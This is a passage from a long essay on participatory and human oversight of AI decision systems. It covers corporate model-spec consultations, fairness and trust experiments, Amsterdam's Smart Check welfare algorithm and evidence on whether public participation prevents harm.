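Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without checking the final proposals with the participants. The reviewers had a reason not to adopt every popular change. Someone who judges a single answer can't see whether a more permissive rule would help a person manipulate thousands of others. But a company could use this argument to reject almost anything, and the participants had no way to challenge it. OpenAI also said it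 was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which users cannot override. On Arnstein's ladder, this process is still consultation, even though it changed some of the rules.

Companies still had the final say in 2026. The January version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as authors and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described collective alignment as something the company was still investing in. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several parts of the company approve the final version.

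*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, objects that Anthropic's constitution settles who decides by saying "Anthropic decides". It adds that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle matters that the public should still be debating. This objection has some merit, but a detailed public document also gives critics more to argue with than a vague or secret one would. The larger problem is that critics can't make the company respond. Lawfare leaves open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will ever have real authority to amend it.

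*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes starting with AI models that governments commission for their own countries. The public would help draft, test, criticise and revise a constitution in repeated rounds. The paper argues that a public mandate gives such a project a democratic legitimacy that a company can't claim. A mandate also makes it clearer whom to consult, since a country has a defined population. But officials with a mandate may still not listen to the public, as happened to people with Robodebt debts.

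### Objections to participation

Participation takes time, and the people most affected may have little to spare. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour and asked them to attend four or five sessions over a year. Eight of the 23 dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Organisations can pay people more and schedule sessions around their work. People's contributions may also remain useful after the project ends. Seven years later, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reused the choices of 19 food-rescue participants, with permission from the original researchers. An organisation could agree with participants at the start on who may reuse their answers and for what.

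Another objection is that the people who take part may not resemble the people affected. Lee and colleagues recruited volunteers by email, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food were represented only by staff of the organisations that serve them. The charity had no contact details for these recipients, and Lee and colleagues thought the recipients knew too little about the delivery process to weigh its effects on everyone else. But recipients can know that a pantry runs out by noon without understanding how food is dispatched. The researchers planned to include them later and teach them something about how the service works.

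Random selection can help when a decision affects the general public, but a small random sample may include nobody from the group that the system harms most. Targeted recruitment is better for finding those people. Some people will still refuse to take part, and *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. An organisation should not treat their refusal as consent.

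Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough to design AI. None of WeBuildAI's participants had a background in programming, but they could say which of two pantries should get a donation of bread, and the software did the mathematics. The method worked with about eight factors that everyone could understand, and Lee and colleagues concede that a system with hundreds would need new techniques.

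People outside a project can also see risks that its official description omits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for benefits, and that the city describes in its public register of algorithms. Eight people helped map how the tool fits into the wider system. They came from the city's staff, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate disputes between residents and the city. Their maps helped the researchers identify possible hazards that the register alone didn't reveal, including the risk that people couldn't contest a wrong decision. The study didn't test whether experts with full access would have found the same hazards, and it relied on intermediaries instead of claimants. However, an ombudsman who hears complaints every week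 may be able to speak for more claimants than any one claimant could.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises a more general objection, which Maas and Moreno Inglés set out and try to answer. He argues that participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or a shared system of cooperation could provide one, but he argues that AI adds none of these. For example, a court or a benefits office already has coercive power, and adopting software doesn't give it more. Himmelreich supports public deliberation about AI but denies that more participation is always better.

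Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They also argue that AI's effects can't be separated from society's, since designers build values into a system when they decide, for instance, what counts as fair. Their first point supports public control over how important institutions use AI, but not participation in every project. People can't opt out of electricity either, and few would want to help design every substation. The two sides disagree less about benefits than they seem to. Himmelreich accepts that AI can be coercive where the institution using it already is, so the effort of participation is much easier to justify for a tool that helps decide who can pay the rent than for one that recommends songs.

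### Participation with teeth

Participation-washing means using participation to make a project look legitimate without giving participants real influence. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organisations may ignore or misuse what the public tells them, or treat it as permission for a bad outcome. If an agency held one workshop with claimants about the colour of its fraud dashboard, it could truthfully announce that claimants had helped to design the system. Claimants might then be worse off than if nobody had asked them, because officials could point to the workshop whenever anyone complained.

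If developers decide whom to invite, which comments matter and when the conversation ends, participants depend on the developers' goodwill, even when the developers are sincere. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare sincere developers to a benevolent dictator, who treats people well but could stop at any time. The comparison is harsh, but it applies to both OpenAI's survey and the agency's workshop. Maas and Moreno Inglés want "participation teeth", meaning legal arrangements that give people power even when the developer would rather not listen.

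One proposal would require each AI project to include an independent person or body trained in public participation. The reasoning is that a law couldn't usefully list the people every project must include, because a hospital and a benefits office affect different groups. The independent person or body would advise on whom to invite and check that developers took participants' input seriously. Developers would also have to publish what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

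Under these rules, the benefits agency couldn't quietly drop a claimants' proposal to raise the fraud threshold. It would have to publish the proposal and its reasons for rejecting it, and the independent checker could judge whether those reasons made sense. But the checker also needs protection, because if the agency chooses, pays and can dismiss them, claimants will depend on the agency's goodwill as much as before. Maas and Moreno Inglés also leave open what happens if the agency and the checker disagree. If the checker could delay the launch until the dispute was resolved, the agency would have a reason to settle it.

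People can also have power because an organisation needs them. 412 Food Rescue can't operate without donors who give food, volunteers who drive it and organisations that accept it, so all three groups could pressure the charity by leaving. The people who eat the food can't easily do that, and they were also the group without models of their own in the vote. Legal rights matter most to people who can't easily leave, including benefits claimants, who have no other agency to turn to.

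Maas and Moreno Inglés propose changing who owns AI systems. In a platform cooperative, the workers or users of an online service own it together and can vote on how it runs. Drivers who owned a delivery app, for example, could change the rule that assigns their jobs without having to persuade a company. Another proposal would place digital services under public or collective ownership at the local, regional, national or global level, with each service managed at the smallest level that works.

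People who own a system together have the final say over it, but like the food charity, they would have to decide how many votes each group gets. Drivers who own an app may vote for rules that suit them and inconvenience customers, and owners who work full-time may outvote those who work one evening a week. Drivers buying a delivery app is also much easier to picture than the public buying the computing power behind the largest AI models, and Maas and Moreno Inglés acknowledge that nobody has a clear plan for collective ownership on that scale.

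## Whether oversight or participation builds trust

Organisations often defend human oversight and participation by arguing that people will trust an AI system more if a person checks it, or if they had a say in it. Researchers have tested this mostly with short descriptions of invented decisions, and they don't all mean the same thing by trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all. Four ideas are easy to confuse:

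| Idea | Meaning | Example from a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to depend on someone who could let you down | A claimant tells the agency about a change in income before checking how it will affect their payments |
| Trustworthiness | Deserving trust, through ability, benevolence (goodwill) and integrity (sound principles) | The agency makes few mistakes and corrects them promptly |
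| Perceived fairness | How fair the process, the information or the outcome seems | The claimant thinks the agency considered all the evidence |
| Acceptance | Going along with a decision, or supporting the process behind it | The claimant repays a debt without appealing |

A claimant who can't face an appeal may accept a decision that seems unfair, and a claimant may also trust an agency that doesn't deserve to be trusted. Surveys can measure how trustworthy an agency seems, but whether it is trustworthy depends on what it does.

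### Having a say without getting one's way

The idea that people care about the process as well as the result draws heavily on experiments on legal disputes. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker had students play a business game, then put some of them on trial for spying on their rivals. In some trials, each side had its own lawyer to present its case, while in others a single investigator gathered the evidence for the judge. Students thought the trials with their own lawyers were fairer, whether they won or lost.

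Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing process control, the chance to present one's case, from decision control, the power to settle the outcome. The judge had decision control in every trial, but students with their own lawyers had more process control. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because it let them influence the verdict indirectly.

Having a say can make a process seem fairer to people even when it can't affect the outcome. In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this by setting students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could give it only once the target was final, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the process as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those with no say did.

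Psychologists call this increase in perceived fairness the voice effect. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) notes that the effect is both instrumental and non-instrumental, since people want to influence the result but also value being heard for its own sake. One explanation is that people take being heard as a sign of respect.

The voice effect helps an agency that has to make unwelcome decisions, but it's also a reason for caution, because the agency can get some of the benefit by listening politely and changing nothing. Participation requires influence over the decision. Since the voice effect can occur without that influence, a survey in which claimants say they felt heard can't show that they participated.

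### A refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations, human oversight and contestability separately. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, an invented customer who had applied online for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The bank used an AI system to assess applications, and it turned Kim down. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in the purpose of the loan and in three other ways:

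- Half the participants saw how much each fact about Kim had counted and what would have changed the result. The others saw only which facts the bank had asked for.
- Half read that a bank employee checked decisions when the system was unsure. The others read that the process was fully automated.
- A third read that Kim couldn't contest the refusal. Another third read that Kim could object and add information, and that the same system, with the same employee if there was one, would look again. The rest read that a different person would make a completely new decision from the original information.

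The participants then rated two kinds of perceived fairness from −3 to 3. Informational fairness concerned the quality of the information Kim received. Procedural fairness was the average of seven ratings of the process, on matters such as bias, consistency and Kim's chance to speak. The study didn't measure trust or acceptance.

Explanations raised informational fairness, accounting for 22% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. The right to contest raised procedural fairness, accounting for 14% of the equivalent variation. Procedural fairness was the stronger predictor of how fair people thought the whole process was.

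Oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The results were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it did (a Bayes factor of about 7). This is moderate evidence that this kind of oversight has no effect, which is more informative than just failing to detect one.

The result for contestability is a little less impressive than it looks, because one of the seven procedural ratings was about whether the decision could be corrected, and an appeal almost guarantees a higher score on that. That rating rose much more than the others. Ratings of Kim's voice also improved, from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. But they stayed below zero, as did ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome, so on average participants still thought Kim had too little say.

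It's also odd that the two kinds of appeal did about equally well, since only one let Kim add new information and so should have given Kim more process control. An earlier study by Lyons and colleagues found that people preferred appeals that allowed new information, but its participants compared several kinds of appeal, whereas each reader of Kim's story saw only one.

Participants' comments may explain why oversight made so little difference. Seventy-five of the 267 wanted more human involvement, including some who had read about the bank employee. They may have thought of the decision as the machine's even when someone checked it. Others liked automation because it was quick or because they believed it was free of human prejudice. Oversight slightly lowered ratings of consistency and lack of bias, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

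Appeals don't always make a process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues on social media moderation, in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness. Reading that someone else can appeal is also very different from writing an appeal, waiting for an answer and perhaps losing again.

### When a human makes the decision

A later experiment found a large benefit from human involvement. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that used AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. The researchers designed the experiment after interviewing the 21 people who had also discussed how they would contest such a decision. In one version, the AI assessed a reported home and its result determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the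 other, a civil servant considered the AI's result and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter.

People in this experiment rated the combination of AI and civil servant as more trustworthy than the AI alone, with higher scores for ability, benevolence and integrity. They also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Neither the choice between fixed rules and probabilities nor the choice between public records and camera footage clearly affected the AI's perceived integrity.

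Higher ratings of ability and integrity statistically accounted for the difference in perceived fairness. This is consistent with people thinking a process is fairer when they consider the decision-maker competent and principled. It isn't proof, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who disliked the process could have given it low ratings on everything.

People still doubted the city's goodwill when a human decided. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence averaged −0.49 with the civil servant, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. People who agreed with the city's rental policy tended to rate the decision-maker's integrity higher, so some of the distrust may have been about the policy. Adding a civil servant who applies the same policy wouldn't remove that distrust.

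Experiments in Finland also support human involvement. *Algorithmic governance* (Hillo, Vento and Erkkila, 2025) tested responses to automated decisions in child protection with a representative sample of 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Both groups considered the decisions more legitimate when humans had discretion over them and when the algorithm was transparent. Legitimacy is close to acceptance because it concerns whether people see a way of governing as rightful.

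The effects were larger among the administrators. Officials who choose safeguards that reassure them may therefore overestimate how much those safeguards will reassure the public.

### Deciding with advice or supervising

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains why their two experiments had different results. In one, a bank employee supervised an AI that made the decisions. In the other, a civil servant made the decisions with advice from an AI. People may value a human who makes the decisions more than one who checks the AI's decisions.

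The experiments differed in other ways, though. One was about a private bank and the other about a city that residents can't avoid dealing with. The rental experiment also asked detailed questions about the decision-maker before it asked about fairness, which may have drawn attention to the civil servant. The bank employee checked only uncertain cases, but that probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues found no benefit even when a human supervised every decision.

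Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested the human's role more directly. They randomly assigned 1,598 American online workers to read about one of four procedures. Each person saw their assigned procedure in three settings: searching people for weapons in risky parts of a city, admitting pupils to a school, and deciding where refugees should live. Participants rated the procedure's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

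| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Officials get the algorithm's assessment but always make their own | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| Officials decide without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.9 |
| Officials usually rely on the algorithm and sometimes make their own assessment | 4.84 | 5.0 |
| The algorithm decides and officials can't overrule it | 4.64 | 4.8 |

These results support and refine the explanation. Officials had the final say in both mixed procedures. When they mostly followed the algorithm and usually didn't study cases themselves, fairness was only 0.20 points higher than under full automation, and it rose another 0.36 points when they studied every case. People therefore seem to value the official's independent work more than the formal power to decide.

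The differences are small. Even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale, and scores did not differ significantly between officials working alone and officials who usually followed the algorithm. These results might encourage a government that wants to hand most of its decisions to software.

Perceived accuracy explains much of why people preferred the careful combination to officials working alone, as they expected two assessments to be better than one. The meta-analysis of human-AI combinations suggests that this expectation, though reasonable, is often wrong. People still disliked full automation when the researchers took perceived accuracy into account.

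It also matters which human and what task people have in mind. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2018 American experiment in which people thought algorithms were about as fair as humans at assigning work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee. In another, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers when a picture suggested that few of the city's officers were Black. A human in the loop is unlikely to reassure people who expect that human to be prejudiced against them.

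### More trust and less control

People can trust a government more for using AI and still feel that they're losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each read about tax administration, welfare benefits and decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. Some descriptions had humans doing the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and described the benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three problems:

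- Dependency means that the government loses the staff and skills it would need to stop using AI.
- Poor contestability means that people can't fully challenge what the AI decides.
- Poor assessability means that people can't find out how the AI reached its decisions.

The researchers measured trust by asking whether the government acts in citizens' interests and makes quick, good decisions. They measured perceived loss of control by asking whether anonymous forces make the decisions that affect people's lives.

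Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised perceived loss of control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. An agency that surveyed only trust would count this as a success and miss the second effect.

Mentioning any of the three problems lowered trust below its level in the human version and raised perceived loss of control to around 5.4. Roughly two-thirds of those who read about a problem wanted the government to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which governments win trust with efficient services and so use AI more widely, until people notice what they have given up.

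The comparison isn't quite even-handed, because nobody read a warning about human officials. A paragraph about lost files and prejudiced clerks might also have reduced trust in them. The experiment also didn't include an AI system with a good appeals process, so it suggests that people dislike being unable to challenge decisions, but not that an appeal would restore their trust. The loan experiment makes that plausible, though it measured fairness rather than trust.

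### Whether taking part builds trust

There is less evidence about participation, and most of it comes from outside AI. *Bringing Science Closer to Build Trust in Participatory Science Communication* (2026), a conference talk, describes the evidence linking participation to trust in science as scarce and mixed.

*From participation to trust?* (Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 725 people participated to different degrees in designing an article. Those who took an active part thought the scientist was more benevolent and had more integrity, but they didn't think the scientist was more expert or the article more credible. Most of the effects depended on how much people had wanted to participate beforehand.

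This reaction seems sensible, because inviting people to help shows goodwill but doesn't make a scientist more knowledgeable. Claimants who help design benefits software might similarly think better of the agency's motives without believing that the software makes fewer mistakes. If the rental experiment is a guide, this could make decisions seem somewhat fairer, because perceived integrity was linked to perceived fairness there. Perceived benevolence had no clear link to fairness once the researchers accounted for ability and integrity.

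People who merely knew that others had participated were also more willing to trust the scientist. This may be the more useful result for a benefits agency, since most claimants will never sit on a panel, but participation-washing exploits the same effect.

These results may not carry over to AI decisions, because a claimant can't ignore a decision to stop their benefits the way a reader can ignore an article. Participation can also raise doubts about competence. In citizen science, members of the public help with research. Momme, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) found that people saw this as well-meaning, but that it challenged their ideas about who counts as an expert. Claimants might have similar doubts about software that other claimants helped to design.

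*Participation Builds Trust, Not Framing* (Goes, Thépaut and colleagues, 2026) also links participation to trust. It reports a Dutch experiment on energy policy in which trust rose modestly after people worked through policy trade-offs and gave their views, regardless of how the researchers framed the exercise. Trust rose in both the treated and the control groups, so the experiment is better evidence about framing than about participation.

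### Accepting a decision that goes against you

Losing a vote is a harder test of whether participation builds trust. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, political scientists' term for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the researchers arranged for everyone to lose every vote.

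About half the participants had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of other people's views before they learned the result. The display placed each interviewee according to how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on people to read about their lives and hear recordings of them explaining their experiences. This design let the researchers separate the effect of speaking from the effect of hearing others.

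The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but it didn't significantly increase their trust in the decision. Seeing the display did. Among people who hadn't done the interview, it raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations. It had much less effect on those who had:

effect of the display on interviewees' trust = 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so took losing harder. One said that a win would mean "they must have listened" and a loss would mean the opposite. Asking people for their views can therefore raise expectations that the decision disappoints. Hearing other people's reasons may help more, because it shows the losers that their opponents aren't simply ignorant or selfish.

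The display also seemed to make people more willing to comply with the decision, though the evidence was weaker. The display didn't change their opinions on the proposals. People can accept losing a vote without being persuaded, which is much of what losers' consent requires.

This evidence is about using AI to run a consultation. The AI interviewed people and predicted their opinions, but it didn't decide anything about them, and they had no say in how it worked. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would trust benefits software more if they had helped to set its rules. The participants also had no wages or jobs at stake. Someone who loses their benefits may be much less impressed by a stranger's reasons.

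### Trust that the system has not earned

The participants in Fulay and colleagues' experiment trusted a decision more after seeing the display, although their votes had no effect on the outcome. The researchers had chosen the outcome in advance and selected the interviewees on the display to match it. This was reasonable because they wanted to study people who had lost, but a government could use the same methods to present a decision it had already made as the public's choice.

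Trust in a system is justified when people have it because the system deserves it. Suppose an agency announces that a caseworker studies every claim and makes the final decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest that people would consider this fairer than full automation. If the caseworker has only 15 seconds per claim and approves nearly everything, the announcement would still make the process seem fairer, but it wouldn't prevent any mistakes. Participants in the study could judge a procedure only by its description, and the same is true of most people in real life.

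Yurrita and colleagues warn that organisations could use explanations to make a system look fairer than it is. The option to appeal could have the same effect even if no appeal ever succeeded, just as placebo settings made people happier with a social media feed.

Unearned trust does practical harm as well. A claimant who believes that a careful human made the decision is less likely to question it, so the agency hears fewer complaints and takes longer to notice a faulty rule. The people who are wrongly refused are the first to be harmed. Distrust can also be unjustified, as when people reject a model that forecasts better than they do. An organisation that only tries to raise trust will correct this mistake but may create unearned trust.

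A better aim is for trust to rise when a safeguard works and fall when it doesn't. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that reviewers catch most planted errors and telling others that reviewers catch hardly any. If both groups gave the same fairness ratings, the mere presence of a reviewer would be reassuring them. People might notice the difference, since participants in Wuttke and colleagues' study lost trust when they learned that decisions were hard to challenge. The study's results also suggest that an agency can't rely on trust that depends on people not knowing how its safeguards work.

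## Whether participation prevents harm

Claimants who help design a benefits agency's software may trust the agency more and still lose money because of a faulty rule in the software. Greater trust therefore doesn't show that participation makes such losses less common. Any reduction is also hard to measure, because prevented harms have no victims to count.

Participation could prevent harm in several ways. Claimants might notice that a goal is wrong, or tell the designers something they don't know, such as that seasonal workers earn most of their income in a few months. They might also refuse the project, which would prevent any harm it could do but also any benefit.

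To show that this works, a study needs a comparison group, a measure of harm, and a record of what the participants changed. Suppose 40 benefits offices are about to adopt the same fraud software. A researcher picks 20 at random and gives each a panel of claimants with the power to change the software's settings. A year later, the offices without panels have wrongly investigated 45 of every 1,000 honest claimants, and those with panels 30:

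harm prevented = harm without participation − harm with participation = 45 − 30 = 15 per 1,000

The record of what the panels changed matters because staff may take more care when a panel is watching. If the panels changed nothing, their input can't explain a difference in the number of wrongful investigations. The researcher would also have to check for other harms, since a panel could eliminate wrongful investigations by switching the software off.

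The direct evidence on AI discussed here falls well short of this standard, since it consists of individual cases, none of which is a controlled study. Even the Pittsburgh food charity's project lacked the right comparison. Mushkani's atlas documents influence, but that does not prove that a system did less harm.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to have a model, Smart Check, take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate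 fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It turned these into a risk score and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates. "Everyone was against it," recalls Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After the council's feedback, the city removed variables, including some that could introduce bias, such as age. The council still opposed the plan after two more meetings. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The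 council considered the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, and the software would have scored more than 1,500 others to find them. The city was also looking for serious errors, so more applications deserved a second look than the council's figure suggests. But the objection concerns whether the city should profile everyone who asks for help, which neither the exact number nor a more accurate model would settle.

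The council could advise but not veto, and the city carried on. Its first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model, which depend on what counts as fair:

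| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly investigated, but flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly. According to the Pulitzer Center, some researchers think the people most affected should have more say in how to define fairness.

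The city then changed the weights of the training cases so that the model would treat applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities more alike. This removed most of the gap between them. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the change widened that gap.

In the live pilot in 2023, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. One reason was that more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags. The model was also biased, which was harder to explain. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the original problem.

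Accounts of the pilot differ on whether it had a proper comparison group. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which ruled out a direct comparison. The City of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms may explain the discrepancy. According to the entry, an enforcement employee checks each application after the model has labelled it, and someone who has already seen the label can't provide an independent benchmark.

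### Who deserves the credit

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, 20 months after the council asked the city to end the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", a problem found in testing. Staff wanted about another year to improve the model. If the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have kept using it over the council's objections.

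Smart Check therefore ended mostly because of testing. The council deserves some credit for the changes to the variables, but it's unclear whether these prevented any wrongful investigations. The published results compare the model before and after the city reweighted its training data, not with and without the variables the city dropped. The model also had no direct information about gender or nationality, yet it still treated men and women, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, differently.

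The council's letter looks better as a forecast. Van der Vliet says the possibility of discrimination was one reason the council hadn't wanted a pilot. If the city had listened to the council in March 2022, it would not have tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It would also have saved part of the roughly €500,000 it spent on the project, plus the €35,000 it paid the consulting firm Deloitte.

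It's less clear that stopping earlier would have reduced discrimination. While developing the model, the city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. It went back to those caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check. Van der Vliet replies that the council had always considered the old process discriminatory, but the tests gave the city figures it couldn't easily dismiss. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Refusing a system leaves the existing process in place, so an estimate of the harm prevented has to subtract the harm that process continues to cause.

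The city abolished the council in January 2024, not long after it discontinued the model. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam* (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check or suggest a connection to it. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now present Smart Check as an example of participation. They credit the council with "valuable input" and add that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but omit that the council had asked it to, so a reader could easily conclude that the consultation had worked.

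### Stopping a system from outside

Tenants in Brooklyn had more success in 2019, when their landlord planned to replace the keys at Atlantic Plaza Towers with facial recognition. Gilman recounts in *Democratizing AI*, a 2023 policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, that the tenants worried about the technology's accuracy for women and people of color. They also feared that the landlord would use the data as evidence for evictions or share it with the police. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

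Dutch activists also stopped a system that was already running. From 2014 the national government used SyRI, a secret algorithm that combined personal data from many databases to look for possible welfare fraud. Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, reports that the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had both raised major objections. The government used it anyway, until the activists went to court and won a ban.

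Nobody had invited the tenants or the activists to help with design, but they had influence because they could involve lawyers, and a court can stop a government that has ignored its own advisers. Amsterdam's council met regularly with the people building the model but couldn't make them stop. The tenants' and activists' cases are good evidence that affected people can block a system. They are weaker evidence about whether blocking it prevented harm, since the tenants never lived with the cameras and no one can count how often the doors would have failed to open.

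A legal right to be consulted can also fail. American home-care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have to record their hours and locations in an app. Federal law required states to seek "stakeholder input" when they introduced this system but didn't define the term. Gilman reports that labor and disability advocates had no part in the decisions. Nancy Morrell, who cares for her disabled sister, couldn't get into the app for several weeks. Her pay arrived late, and the system flagged many of her shifts for no apparent reason. She also had to clock in and out up to four times a day, which interrupted her sister's care.

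The workers apparently never got the chance to participate, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure of participation. It does show that the word "input" gives little protection when officials can decide what it means. Gilman believes that consulting people earlier could have avoided such problems. This is plausible for the login failures, which a week of testing with a few carers would probably have exposed. Carers might also have objected to location tracking, but the states would still have had to follow federal law.

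### The environmental evidence

Gilman makes the broader claim that evidence from many fields indicates that public participation, "when done right", helps to avert the harmful effects of new projects. The qualification is reasonable, since a badly run meeting is unlikely to achieve much. But it also makes the claim hard to test, because any failure could be explained by saying that the process was done wrong.

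Much of the support for the idea that participation prevents harm comes from American environmental law. Before a federal agency approves a major project that may significantly affect the environment, such as a highway, it has to publish an assessment of the effects and let the public comment. Gilman cites studies finding that these requirements led to better environmental outcomes and prompted agencies to abandon unpopular projects. A 2008 review for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that participation is on average associated with better results. The review judged results by the quality of decisions, their legitimacy, and people's capacity to take part in later ones, so better results did not necessarily mean less environmental harm.

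Other researchers are more doubtful. *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?* describes claims that link participation to social and ecological outcomes as "often presumed, but rarely proven". The improvements that studies do find depend heavily on the quality of the process.

Most of this evidence comes from scattered case studies, so Newig, Jager and colleagues combined 307 cases of public decisions about the environment, mostly from North America and Europe, in a single analysis. This allows comparison between decisions in which the public had a large role and those in which it had a small one. They also point out that earlier research had paid little attention to whether the results of participation inform policy and get implemented. This gap is important because a strict condition in a factory's permit protects a river only if somebody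 enforces it.

Such a comparison is far better evidence than a few success stories, but the agencies chose how much participation to allow. An agency that already wants to protect a river may also be more willing to invite environmental groups. If its decisions turn out greener, participation may be the reason, or the agency may have made the same decisions without it. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the agencies don't choose the level of participation.

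### Two trials in Uganda

In 2004, the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson ran the best-known trial of this kind. They tested whether villagers in Uganda could improve their local clinics by monitoring them. Randomly chosen communities received a report card on their clinic and met to discuss it. Villagers and health workers then met and agreed on what each would do. A year later, these communities had about a third fewer deaths among children under five than the others. More people were using the clinics, and treatment had improved.

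Participation in AI lacks this sort of evidence, with a comparison group and a harm that matters. Development agencies were already spending heavily on similar ideas, and the result made those ideas more attractive, but a larger test did not reproduce it.

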